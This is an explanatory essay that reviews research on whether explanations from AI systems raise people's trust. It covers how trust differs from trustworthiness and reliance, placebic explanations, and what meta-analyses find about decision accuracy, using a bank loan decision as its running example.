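# Are explanations enough to make AI outputs trustworthy?

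## What do trust, trustworthiness and explanation mean for AI outputs?

Explainable AI is research that aims to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system generally works. It exists because many of the most accurate systems are "black boxes" that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data and are too complex for even an expert to follow. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems in decisions about people, and those people often want reasons. A common argument for giving reasons is that people will then trust the system.

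The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, cast doubt on this argument in its policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019). Explanations "might help increase trust in the short term", it wrote, but they do not necessarily lead to systems with trustworthy outputs, and they do not ensure that the organisations deploying a system make trustworthy claims about what it can do. People who understand what led to a decision feel more confident in it. If the explanation is convincing but misleading, their confidence is false, and they may depend on the system more than its effectiveness or safety justifies. The Society therefore suggested that explainability may be only a first step, and pointed to the audits, second opinions and appeals already used for important human decisions.

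The Society reported no experiment for any of this. The sentence about the short term has no footnote, and the works cited just before it are a review of the social science of explanation, an essay by the philosopher Onora O'Neill and an article on the supposed inscrutability of algorithms. (The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* web page now carries a notice that its content may not represent the Society's current position.) The argument also contains two claims that need different evidence. Experiments with people can test whether explanations raise trust and whether the increase lasts. Judging whether an explained output deserves trust requires evidence about the system and the organisation behind it, which a survey of users cannot provide.

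Suppose a bank uses a model trained on past borrowers' records to decide loan applications. The model refuses a woman's application, and the bank's letter lists three factors: she uses a high share of her available credit, she moved recently, and she missed a payment last year. A loan officer, who can overrule the model, sees the same three factors. Both have an explanation, but how they should respond to it depends on the differences between trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

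### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, or on its maker, while something is at risk. The risk is essential because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on trust, nobody would need to trust a party that was guaranteed not to let them down. Reliance is acting on an AI output, whatever the person feels about the system. A loan officer whose manager orders him to follow an AI's score relies on it even if he thinks it worthless. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, includes the distinction between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour as one of its six principles.

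Researchers also need to measure trust and reliance separately. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reliance shows in how people use a system, whereas measures of trust generally ask people to reflect on their own attitude.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, link explanation and trust more closely. They build on a philosophical account that defines trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. By that standard, an officer who re-reads the file behind every refusal relies on the model without trusting it much, while one who signs whatever it recommends trusts it a great deal. In practice, trust saves the work of checking. This is a real benefit if the model is good, but if it is bad, nobody makes the checks that would have caught its errors.

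Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties that make a system, or those behind it, deserve trust for a stated purpose. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill argues for putting trustworthiness first, because trust is valuable when people place it in trustworthy agents and activities and damaging when they place it in untrustworthy ones. Yet much research studies attitudes of trust on their own, often through polls. The results are popular with political parties and advertisers because they are useful for influencing the people polled. They offer little to a person deciding whom to trust, who needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

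O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* distinguishes evidence of trust from evidence of trustworthiness. In a 2007 UK poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures do not help anyone judge a particular doctor or journalist. O'Neill also argues that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, despite what advertisers like to suggest. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to find than evidence of trust because the untrustworthy have to hide that they are untrustworthy. She concludes that forms of audit which encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

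O'Neill was writing about people and institutions, and not all three of her kinds of evidence apply to a machine. A credit model can be competent and reliable, but honesty applies to the bank that describes the model to its customers and the firm that sold it. The Royal Society's sentence likewise covers both a system's outputs and the claims made by those who deploy it, and a bank can do well on one and fail on the other.

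Since trust and trustworthiness can each be present or absent, there are four combinations.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Well-placed trust: an officer follows a model that predicts repayment well | Misplaced trust: a judge puts great faith in a racist system for assessing defendants |
| The person does not trust it | Misplaced mistrust: an elderly driver ignores a navigation system that works very reliably | Well-placed refusal: an officer sets aside a model that does no better than guessing |

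*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of the judge and the driver. An explanation that simply raises trust moves people from the bottom row to the top row in both columns, which helps the driver but harms the judge. To help the people who receive it, an explanation has to move them up in the left column and down in the right one, so it must depend in some way on whether the system is any good.

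### Trust in a particular contract

The phrase "trusting the AI" leaves out what the person trusts it to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls this a contract, meaning a specific behaviour that the user expects of the model, whether agreed or merely understood. For the bank's model, one contract is that it predicts repayment correctly, another is that it does not discriminate by race, and a third is that it keeps personal data private. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI include other possible contracts, such as resistance to attack and redress for people whom a system has harmed. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and it may keep one contract while breaking another.

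In this account, a person trusts a model to keep a contract when she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She is vulnerable only if she sees a bad outcome as possible and would mind it. For the loan officer, the bad outcome is that an approved applicant later defaults. For the applicant, it is a refusal, or a higher interest rate, on a loan she deserves. Jacovi and colleagues add in passing that the applicant must have a choice about whether to use the model. Someone applying to a bank that scores everybody has no such choice, so her position is closer to exposure than to trust. Because trust requires vulnerability, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, with nothing at stake for them, evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness.

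The most useful part of the account is its test for warranted trust. Trust is warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it, so that trust would fall if trustworthiness fell. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished screen design. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better-looking interfaces and better models. But if a user trusts the model because of its interface, someone could secretly ruin the model and the user's trust would stay the same. That trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. Researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The amount of change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

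Ferrario and Loi point out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so a causal link between them does not ensure the right amount of trust. An officer's trust might rise and fall with the model's quality and still be far too high throughout. The test detects only trust that is unrelated to quality, so a second test must then assess how well the level of trust suits the level of quality.

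Warranted trust has two possible sources. Jacovi and colleagues call the first intrinsic trust, which arises when the user observes how the model reasons and the reasoning matches what she already believes good reasoning on the task looks like. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies for a diagnosis. An explanation can produce intrinsic trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and has relevant expectations to compare it with. A layperson can easily read a small decision tree for a specialised medical task, but she gains nothing from it because she doesn't know which branches a competent doctor would accept. She might still have a modest expectation, for example that a model judging a text should ignore the number of commas in it, and an explanation could confirm that the model does ignore them.

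Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The user doesn't need to know how the model works. She needs results from tests or actual use, or the word of an expert who has examined the model, and she needs reason to think the tests resemble the cases she cares about. The bank's letter, with its three factors, can support intrinsic trust but provides no basis for extrinsic trust.

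Explanations can sometimes make a model more useful, as well as reveal quality it already had. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about loan applicants and is right half the time. An explanation shows that it is right for 80% of applicants with long credit records and for 20% of an equally large group with short ones. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for the first group, reverse its answers for the second, and be right 80% of the time. (The case is from Jacovi and colleagues; the percentages are only for illustration.) On this view, when people say they trust a model to be correct, they mean that they can tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, which high average accuracy alone does not let them do.

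Kästner and colleagues go further and include the user's grounds for belief in their definition of trustworthiness. For them, a system is trustworthy to a given person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. A new system for detecting cancer can then be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. Under this definition, a good explanation makes the system more trustworthy to the oncologist without changing any of its outputs. The Royal Society's argument still holds, since it concerns the outputs, but whether explanations increase trustworthiness depends on the definition. It is clearer to keep trustworthiness as a property of the system and those behind it, and to treat a person's grounds for believing in it separately, because otherwise "explanations increase trustworthiness"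 can mean either that the model improved or that somebody learned something about it.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output or how the system generally works. The main kinds of explanation provide quite different information.

- A feature attribution gives each input a weight for how strongly it pushed the output one way or the other. The bank's three factors are the top of such a list.
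- A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have led to a different output, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been using a third of her available credit.
- An example-based explanation presents similar cases, here perhaps five past borrowers with records like hers and what became of their loans.
- A language model, which is a system that generates text, can produce written reasons: a passage of ordinary prose offered as the justification for its answer.
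- An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, so that no separate explanation is necessary.

A model's interpretability depends on its size as well as its type. Ferrario and Loi observe that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no easier to understand than a black box. For larger models, developers usually turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. Attributions and counterfactuals are often post-hoc. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanations may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. The Royal Society warned that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but inaccurate.

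The Society drew on social science to note that people want to know why one decision was made instead of another, expect to hear only some of the causes, and find causes more convincing than probabilities, even when the mechanism is purely statistical. A letter that lists three factors suits these preferences very well. But a bank's model may use many more inputs, and the reader cannot tell from a short list how much it omits.

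### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Kästner and colleagues gave the name "explainability-trust hypothesis" to the assumption that explainability is "a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". They quote a dozen papers that assert something similar outright and five that are more cautious, all of which refer to an "appropriate" degree of trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that papers generally assumed explainability or transparency would "build trust" but rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate or reliable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) still puts explainability first in bringing about trustworthiness.

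Much of the early funding and methods for explainable AI came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In a retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) described the goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A programme update by Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions a user of an opaque system would want answered, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

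Those questions suggest a more careful hypothesis than the one in the dozen blunt papers. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) proposes "by hypothesis" that a good and satisfying explanation helps the user form a good mental model, meaning a working idea of what the system does, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance with the system. Each of these steps can fail. An explanation might satisfy a user but leave her with a poor mental model, or give her a good one that she fails to apply when an output is wrong.

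An experimenter can test the blunt hypothesis by comparing how much people trust a system with and without explanations. To test the careful hypothesis, the experimenter has to know which outputs were correct and look for appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Explanations could easily increase trust without producing appropriate reliance.

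There are good reasons to expect explanations to help. People are slow to adopt systems they do not understand, and *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) links this to research on trust at work, where an early form of trust develops from finding the other party predictable. Even a partial explanation may make a system more predictable to its user. An explanation also gives a person a reason to trust a system if it fits her idea of a good decision. For example, a loan officer who sees missed payments and heavy borrowing in a list of the factors behind a model's decision, and not the applicant's first name, has learned something in the model's favour, provided the list accurately reflects how the model made the decision.

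The argument that holds up best is that accurate explanations can help people understand a system, and understanding it often helps them justify their beliefs about how well it works. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a claim about epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, not about psychology. It would hold even if explanations didn't change people's feelings, which matters because experiments on those feelings have given mixed results. But it depends heavily on the explanations being accurate.

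Explanations can also expose faults. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments with users, treats this as a second use of explanations that the usual hypothesis leaves out. It cites a case in which an explanation revealed that a model had based its decision on a false causal relation. The explanation succeeds here by lowering trust, which supports the careful hypothesis and counts against the blunt one. Kästner and colleagues list the exposure of faults among their reasons why explanations may fail to raise trust. They add that the person may already trust the system completely, or may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

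Ferrario and Loi accept that explainability fosters trust only when it justifies a belief that the system is trustworthy and when that belief leads people to monitor the system less. They doubt that it does this for direct users, because a bank officer who reads the explanation of every refusal is still monitoring the system. But they think it may do so for the public, who trust the officer and the model as a pair. If officers use explanations to catch errors, applicants have better grounds for trusting the bank's decisions, but only as long as the officers do not trust the model completely.

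### What the loan letter leaves open

The bank could send the same letter, word for word, whether its model was good or bad. The applicant has three factors in her hand and still does not know

- whether those factors drove the refusal, or whether a separate method produced a tidy story about it afterwards;
- whether the missed payment really happened, and who reported it to the bank;
- how often the model turns down people who would have repaid, and whether it does so more often to people like her;
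- whether "a short time at her present address" stands in for something that the bank has no business using, such as her ethnic origin;
- how much any of the three would have to change before the answer became yes;
- who at the bank can reverse the decision, and who has to answer for it if it was a mistake.

The loan officer knows more about the bank, but his list is not much shorter. He does not know

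- how often the model is right about applicants with records like this one;
- what would have become of the people it refused, since the bank never lent to them and so never found out;
- whether this year's applicants still resemble the past borrowers on whose records the developers trained it;
- whether the seller's claims for the model rest on tests that resemble the bank's own customers;
- whether to overrule it in this case, given that the same three factors could sit just as comfortably beside a wrong refusal.

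## Do explanations raise trust in AI, and does the rise last?

On average, people report slightly more trust in AI systems that come with explanations. The broadest evidence is *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many earlier studies into a weighted average. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. Of the 1,305 they found, 90 met their criteria. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was between 0.19 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

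Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. Here that share is about 4%, and the other 96% reflects other factors, such as the system's record and the user's temperament. An effect of this size is small but not negligible. If half of a large group received explanations and half did not, roughly 58% of those who received them would be above the midpoint for trust, compared with 42% of those who did not.

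The results behind the average also vary widely between studies. According to Atf and Lewis's test of heterogeneity, about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between studies, and the rest is due to chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others. A bank therefore can't tell from the average how its own letter will affect its customers' trust.

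The preprint contains careless inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis report a correlation of 0.204 from a model that assumes one true value for all studies and 0.196 from a model that lets the value vary. A few paragraphs later, they give the second figure as 0.194 and its test statistic as 7.68 instead of 17.1. The lower statistic would imply a margin of error from about 0.14 to 0.24, but they print 0.174 to 0.210. They call the result "moderate" in the abstract, "weak" in the results and "low" in the conclusion, although their own scale classes anything between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. They also excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and do not explain how they got correlations from those studies.

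None of these mistakes would turn a weak relationship into a strong one, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place. A correlation also doesn't show whether explanations make people trust a system or people who already trust it judge its explanations more kindly. Only an experiment that gives explanations to some people and not to others can distinguish between the two.

### A loan experiment with 15 people

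*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) describes one such experiment, which resembles the bank case. Participants played a web game in which they reviewed loan applications with advice from an AI. Each participant worked with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate because Sunny had scrambled 40% of the answers it learned from. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

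| Explanation | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Basic: which factors mattered most | 3.51 |
| Contextual: more detail about the case | 3.87 |
| Interactive: the participant could query the model | 4.22 |

Mean trust rises at every step in the table, and the highest mean is more than one point above the lowest on a five-point scale. But the experiment had only 15 participants. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so each mean comes from about four people, and one unusually trusting person could shift it noticeably. The paper states that a sample-size calculation showed 15 people were enough to detect medium-sized effects, which is hard to believe with groups this small.

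Sunny reports that having an explanation influenced novices most, while experts showed "calibrated trust", meaning that their trust in each of the two models matched how good it was. He gives no figures for either group, and with 15 people spread over three levels of expertise and four kinds of explanation, some combinations can have had only one person or none. The claim is plausible, but *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a larger difference between novices and experts. Its participants could switch from their own first answer to the AI's. When a wrong suggestion came with a text explanation, participants without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time, and those with experience 36.9%. But when the explanation was a bar chart, experienced participants followed wrong suggestions 59.0% of the time.

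Sunny observed that participants were readier to accept the worse model if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, and that they often treated an understandable decision as a fair one. This matters more for the Royal Society's argument than the four means do. An applicant who has just read a letter listing three tidy factors could easily mistake an understandable decision for a fair one.

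### Saying and doing

Sunny measured trust only by asking people about it, and 60 of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis pooled used surveys or questionnaires. Their correlation therefore mainly reflects how much people say they trust AI, which can differ from how they act. In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), 40 participants in virtual reality used a public transport assistant that could plan trips and request connections. Half received explanations. The researchers measured explicit trust with a questionnaire and implicit trust through the participants' behaviour. Explanations significantly raised explicit trust but not implicit trust.

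Explanations can raise reported trust without changing behaviour for several reasons. A questionnaire measures a general attitude, but what people do also depends on how much time they have, how serious a mistake would be and whether they have an alternative. A loan officer may feel better about the model after seeing its three factors and still open every file because the bank's rules require it. A traveller with no other way to find the right bus may follow the assistant with or without an explanation. People in a laboratory may also guess that the study is about explanations and rate the system generously. And since the experiment had only 40 participants, it could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

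People who say they trust an AI more are somewhat more likely to act on its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, participants' reported trust had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice. Squared, that means stated trust is associated with about 18% of the variation in following the advice. Some participants who distrusted the system looked at the underlying evidence instead. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

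Researchers have often blurred the distinction between trust and reliance. Few studies define trust at all. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) cites a well-known experiment that defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, which is reliance. He also notes that many trust questionnaires exist, but nobody had validated one specifically for AI before his own work. He judges the evidence that explanations increase trust "inconclusive". Some of the disagreement between the 90 studies may well come from researchers using "trust" to mean two different things.

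### Explanations with nothing in them

Explanations might raise trust even when they tell people nothing. A famous psychology experiment, published by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978, gives reason to think so. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier. A reason like the last one, which has the form of a justification but no content, is called placebic.

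Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group of ten received no explanations. A second received real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs and how certain each recommendation was. The third received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

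On most of the trust questions, the groups with real and empty explanations gave the same typical rating, 4 out of 5, while the group without explanations typically gave 3. But on the most direct statement, that the participant trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. The content of the real explanations may therefore have raised trust further, but Eiband and colleagues rightly did not run significance tests on groups of ten.

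Explanations also affected what people chose. The app recommended a salad for lunch, against the mother's stated taste. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. Those with real explanations said they had followed the app because it stated high certainty. Those with empty explanations said they wanted the best result for their mother, but the app's only support for the salad being best was that the algorithm had calculated it.

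A larger experiment found that people given empty explanations were as satisfied with the AI as people given real ones, but learned nothing from them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming their state pension. In the practice round, one group read real explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. A second group read explanations that only restated the answer, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual. A third group read none. In the test that followed, the group given real explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none.

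This experiment measured satisfaction rather than trust, and one of its results counts against a placebo effect. People who had read empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people who had read none, though Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be. The earlier studies they review also give mixed results. In one, empty explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine. In another, people given meaningful highlights on an image differed in confidence from those given meaningless ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random.

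The stakes probably matter. Langer's empty reason worked when the favour was small, but people looked at the reason more critically when the researcher had 20 pages to copy. Little is at stake in choosing lunch for an imaginary mother. An applicant who has been refused a loan has a strong motive to read the letter closely, though a loan officer with forty files to review may not.

When an empty, or "placebic", explanation raises trust, that trust is unwarranted, because the same words would suit a ruined model equally well. Most experiments compare explanations with no explanation, so they cannot show whether people responded to the content or just to being told something. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend an empty explanation as a second baseline, much as medical researchers compare a drug with a sugar pill because taking any pill can make patients feel better. Sunny's experiment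 did not have this baseline, so even the rise from 2.98 to 3.51 could in principle be a placebo effect.

### How long does the rise last?

The Royal Society's phrase "in the short term" implies that trust rises and then falls, or at least that the rise can't be relied on to last. Testing this requires measuring trust repeatedly, both in people who get explanations and in people who don't, and very few researchers have done so.

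Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf's *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2016) came closest to finding the pattern. Fifteen people labelled passages of an interview transcript with the help of a program that learned from their corrections, and reported their trust in it at intervals. Among those who saw explanations, trust rose towards the middle of the task and then fell back to where it had started. One participant said they had got "a bit optimistic" before the program began making mistakes. Trust declined throughout among those without explanations, who complained that they could not see how the program made its choices.

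The study by Holliday and colleagues cannot settle whether explanations raise trust only briefly, because the overall difference between the groups with and without explanations was not statistically significant. The ratings seem to show a short-term rise, but the whole task took 60 to 90 minutes, and the paper illustrates each group's pattern with the ratings of two people. It is also more informative to compare the two groups than to compare the start of the session with the end. If trust ended where it began with explanations but fell without them, explanations may have prevented a loss, and that benefit would have lasted to the end of the session.

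*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest test so far. On each of seven working days, 171 people studied a text and took a quiz, with bonus payments for correct answers. A system called PLANT recommended which parts of each text to read, but the researchers secretly wrote the recommendations so that they could control its mistakes. Only some participants could open a short description of how PLANT worked. About half of the participants received a faulty recommendation on the fourth day. Those in this group with access to explanations were then notified that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned, and they could open further details.

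Explanations did not raise trust in the short term. After the first day, average trust was 86.2 out of 100 with explanations and 85.0 without, a difference easily explained by chance. Among participants whose system never failed, explanations made no significant difference at any point in the week. The faulty recommendation did make a significant difference. On the fourth day, trust averaged 74.4 among those who received it and 86.7 among everyone else.

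Explanations may have helped trust recover. On the fifth day, when PLANT was working properly again, trust was 84.8 among people who had received an explanation of the fault and 79.7 among those who had not. Zafari and colleagues call this a trend and reject their hypothesis of a faster recovery because the gap on that day was not significant. But they also found a significant interaction between explanation and time, so trust changed by different amounts in the two groups from the fourth day to the fifth. This gives the hypothesis some support, since it was about how much trust recovered.

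Several features of the study made it hard to detect any effect of explanations. Trust began so high that it had little room to rise. Participants could choose whether to open the explanations, and some said in interviews that they liked having them available even if they would not read them. Others read them and still did not understand how PLANT worked. Participants also knew that university researchers ran the system, which may have reassured them from the start. Some questionnaire items, such as what percentage of the time PLANT performed exactly as instructed, came close to asking about its track record. The null result therefore does not rule out an early rise in trust from explanations. In an earlier essay, Atf and Lewis wrote that explanations can notably enhance "initial trust".

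One of these two studies lasted up to an hour and a half and the other seven days, so they offer little evidence about how long a rise in trust lasts. Zafari and colleagues had planned a longer study, but only 13 of 75 participants finished their seven-week pilot. Dropout on that scale shrinks the sample and can also make trust look steadier than it was, because people who have stopped trusting a system are likely to be among the first to leave.

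Recent work has not established whether the rise in trust lasts. Sunny names repeated exposure as a topic for future research. *Trust Me on This* (2026) measured trust in AI answers before and after people saw an explanation, so it shows the immediate change but not what happens later. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) says earlier research had not answered how people adjust to an AI's advice over repeated natural conversations. The Royal Society's "short term" was a reasonable conjecture in 2019 and remains mostly untested.

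Zafari and colleagues think that once people have used a system for a while, they base their trust on its accuracy and no longer need explanations. If the rise in trust fades for that reason, the fading would be good, because people would be replacing a weak basis for trust with a better one. But participants in their study had a daily quiz to show them whether PLANT's advice was useful. A loan officer rarely gets such feedback, and gets none on refused applicants. Where people cannot check a first impression against experience, trust based on a convincing explanation could last for years, which would be worse than the short-lived rise the Society described.

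### When explanations lower trust

Explanations can also lower trust. Zafari and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations may reveal a system's limits and break the illusion that it is intelligent. According to earlier work that Sunny mentions, trust also tends to fall when an explanation is too complicated for the reader, and it may fall when the system explains two nearly identical cases differently.

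The usual reply is that a fall in trust is a success if the system is poor. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who hold that interpretable models can create either trust or distrust, since they are meant to let users decide whether to trust them. Scharowski likewise argues for "warranted distrust" of AI that does not deserve trust, and wants researchers to measure distrust as well as trust.

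*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides some evidence that bad explanations can make people usefully distrustful. Participants judged whether a language model had answered difficult science and mathematics problems correctly. Exactly half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer. When participants in this group found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. A bad explanation seems to have made them more suspicious, and most of the answers that came with such explanations were wrong.

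Palod and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the explanations were good. Another difficulty is that participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so their distrust may have come before they rated the trace. Someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong, perhaps from knowing some physics, had a reason to call the trace unhelpful.

But if both a rise and a fall in trust count as successes for explanations, no experiment could count against them. Researchers therefore have to check that explanations lower trust in a bad system and not in a good one. Jargon fails this check because it would put people off an excellent model just as quickly. An accurate list of factors would also put people off a good model if it included one that predicted repayment well but looked odd to a layperson, such as the time of day she applied for a loan.

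## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

A loan officer who trusts a model more will probably accept more of its recommendations. His decisions improve only if the extra ones he accepts are mostly correct. Explanations can change how many recommendations he accepts without making him better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

Suppose a loan officer has to predict whether each applicant will repay or default. There are only two possible answers, so he gets the right one whenever he rejects an incorrect recommendation. Without explanations, he accepts 75% of the model's correct recommendations and 50% of its incorrect ones. With explanations, he accepts 90% of the correct ones and 65% of the incorrect ones. If the model is right for 80 of 100 applicants, then without explanations he accepts 60 correct recommendations and rejects 10 incorrect ones, which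 makes 70 correct decisions. With explanations, he accepts 72 correct recommendations and rejects 7 incorrect ones, which makes 79.

| Correct recommendations out of 100 | Officer's correct decisions without explanations | Officer's correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 72 + 7 = 79 |
| 50 | 37.5 + 25 = 62.5 | 45 + 17.5 = 62.5 |
| 40 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 36 + 21 = 57 |

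The officer behaves the same way in all three rows. Explanations make him 15 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, so the gap between his acceptance rates for correct and incorrect ones stays at 25 points. This gap is a simple measure of how well he tells them apart. On average, explanations add 0.15 of a correct decision for each correct recommendation and subtract the same amount for each incorrect one, so whether he makes more correct decisions overall depends only on which kind is more common.

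An experimenter who tested these explanations with the most accurate of the three models would report that they improve decisions. Yet the officer would have made 80 correct decisions with that model by accepting every recommendation unread. If explanations helped him tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, he might accept 90% of the correct ones but only 35% of the incorrect ones. He would then make 85 correct decisions with the best model and 75 with the worst, in each case more than the model would get right alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

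Many experiments cannot show whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones or just make them accept more outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can rise for either reason. Counting how often people accept correct advice is also flawed, because it credits people who had already reached the same answer. Most of the experiments therefore asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people give up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. In the studies the review lists, explanations based on examples or on the features of a case had no effect on appropriate reliance. However, almost all the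 participants were novices, and a third of the experiments used a simulated AI.

### How much explanations add to the AI's advice

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people sorted cases into categories, and every decision was either right or wrong. Haag compared people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received AI advice without one (7,706 participants) and to people who had no AI (4,589 participants).

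The results are standardised differences: the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by how widely individual scores vary.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
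| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

A difference of 0.52 means that an average person with explained advice would do better than about 70% of people with no support. A difference of 0.09 means that the same person would do better than about 54% of people who had the advice without the explanation. No difference would be 50%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer, with the explanation adding very little. A software company could truthfully tell a bank that officers make better decisions with its "explainable AI" than with no AI, even if the explanations contributed nothing.

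A smaller medical study shows the same pattern within one group of people. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. When they also saw an image highlighting what had influenced the AI, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

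Even the figure of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated 17 of the studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as having a high risk. Typical problems were unclear random assignment and researchers dropping participants after the experiment began. The average benefit of explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The low-risk studies do not establish a real benefit, but their interval extends to 0.14, so a small one is possible.

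The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Haag found average benefits of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could easily explain these differences. The averages therefore don't help a bank decide whether to show its officers the main factors behind a refusal or the change that would have reversed it.

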